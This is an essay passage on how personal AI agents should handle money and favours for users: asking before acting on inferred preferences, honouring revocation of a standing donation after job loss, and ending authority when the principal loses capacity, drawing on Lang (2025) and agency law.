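The agent should ask Daniel before it pays, even if it usually predicts his choices correctly. Suppose it is right 90 percent of the time and receives 100 requests like the cousin's. If it pays them all, it gives away $5,000 that Daniel wanted to keep, and he has to ask ten relatives for refunds. If it asks him each time, he has to write 100 short replies. Even the 90 correct payments would be strange gifts, because his relatives would be thanking him for decisions he hadn't made. The agent's evidence is also weaker than it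 looks, since it can't tell from a single choice how much weight Daniel gives to other people's good.

People may not notice when an agent infers that they are willing to make smaller sacrifices. Suppose Ruth twice takes a 7 a.m. call so that colleagues abroad don't have to stay up late. Keverenge reports that users will soon be able to copy a Dot into an email thread and have it find a meeting time. An agent doing this for Ruth might learn to offer 7 a.m. first, and her colleagues would accept. She would then get up early every week without having agreed to it.

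The agent can ask her about what it has noticed, for example, "Do you want to keep taking the early calls, or take turns?" If she tells it to always offer the early time, it has an explicit instruction for favors of that kind and doesn't need to ask again. It also shouldn't assume that she always wants the best deal. If it usually haggles over secondhand furniture for her, it should check with her before haggling with a widowed neighbor who is selling her husband's tools.

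### A standing order after a lost job

An explicit instruction can also become outdated. Suppose Maya earns $4,000 a month. In January, she tells her agent to give 10 percent of her income to a food bank every month and adds, "Don't let me talk myself out of it." In September, she loses her job and starts receiving $1,800 a month in unemployment benefits, while her rent is $1,500. If the benefits count as income, the agent will give away $180 of the $300 she has left after rent.

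Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls the underlying difficulty the Anchoring Problem. He imagines an AI adviser that helps people live by their own values. It may indulge a moment of weakness if it adapts to whatever the user values today, but it can't respond to a real change in her values if it holds her to the ones she started with.

Lang gives three possible explanations for why a user might reject the adviser's account of her values. If Maya says she never meant to include unemployment benefits, the adviser probably misunderstood her. If she says she no longer believes in supporting that food bank, her values may have changed. The third possibility is that she still holds the old values and is making excuses for not living up to them. Lang admits that in the hardest cases, telling a real change from an excuse in conversation can seem "almost hopeless".

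His solution is for the adviser to reason with the user. It asks her what has changed, and expects a fuller explanation when the change is large, sudden and poorly motivated. It may refuse to revise its picture of her until she gives a reason, but it doesn't veto her decision.

This is sensible for an adviser but would be dangerous in an agent with access to Maya's bank account. If the agent is slow to accept that she has changed her mind, she loses money she may need for food, whereas with an adviser she only has to put up with an argument. She should therefore be able to stop the payments without giving a reason. Lang's heavier burden of proof makes more sense for changes that increase her loss. If, a week after losing her job, she told the agent to start giving 60 percent, it should ask why first.

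Her instruction not to let her talk herself out of it is harder to deal with. People sometimes have good reason to distrust their later selves. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas until their ship passed the Sirens. But he foresaw exactly what would tempt him, and the danger would soon be over. Maya may have expected to feel reluctant some months without imagining that she would be out of work.

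The law favors her later self. According to the American Law Institute, a principal can revoke an agent's authority at any time, even after agreeing not to, except in special cases such as a power that secures a debt. Lang also argues, by analogy with Mill's objection to voluntary slavery, that nobody can coherently use a personalized AI to subject herself to one that disregards her own perspective.

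So when Maya says stop, the agent should stop. It can still partly honor her January request by reading her original reasons back to her once. It should read them neutrally, because Lang warns that people may believe an AI's claims about who they are, and that such claims can become self-fulfilling. A remark like "Stopping isn't like you" would pressure her. If she wants a firmer commitment, she can put a year's donations into a donor-advised fund, an account whose money must go to charity, while she still has a salary. She can't take that money back, so the commitment doesn't depend on software ignoring her.

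Maya may also say nothing after losing her job. The American Law Institute says an agent's authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree. Unemployment doesn't clearly meet that standard, since some people give a tenth of their income however little they have. Before the next payment, the agent should ask, "Your salary has stopped. Should I still give 10 percent, and does that include your benefits?" If she hasn't answered by the due date, it should hold the payment and tell her, because she probably couldn't recover a donation she didn't want, while a delay would only get the food bank its money a little late. If she said in January that she wanted to keep giving even if she lost her job, the agent should keep paying until she tells it to stop.

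A loss of capacity can end a gift that the giver wanted to continue. Suppose Ruth's father has his agent send his grandson $50 a month, and the father later develops severe dementia. Under the American Law Institute's rule, the agent's authority ends once the agent learns that the father's loss of capacity is permanent or that a court has found him incapable. The father can keep the authority in force with a written document, but he has to sign it while he still has capacity. An assistant that sets up a long-running gift for him should tell him this at the start.
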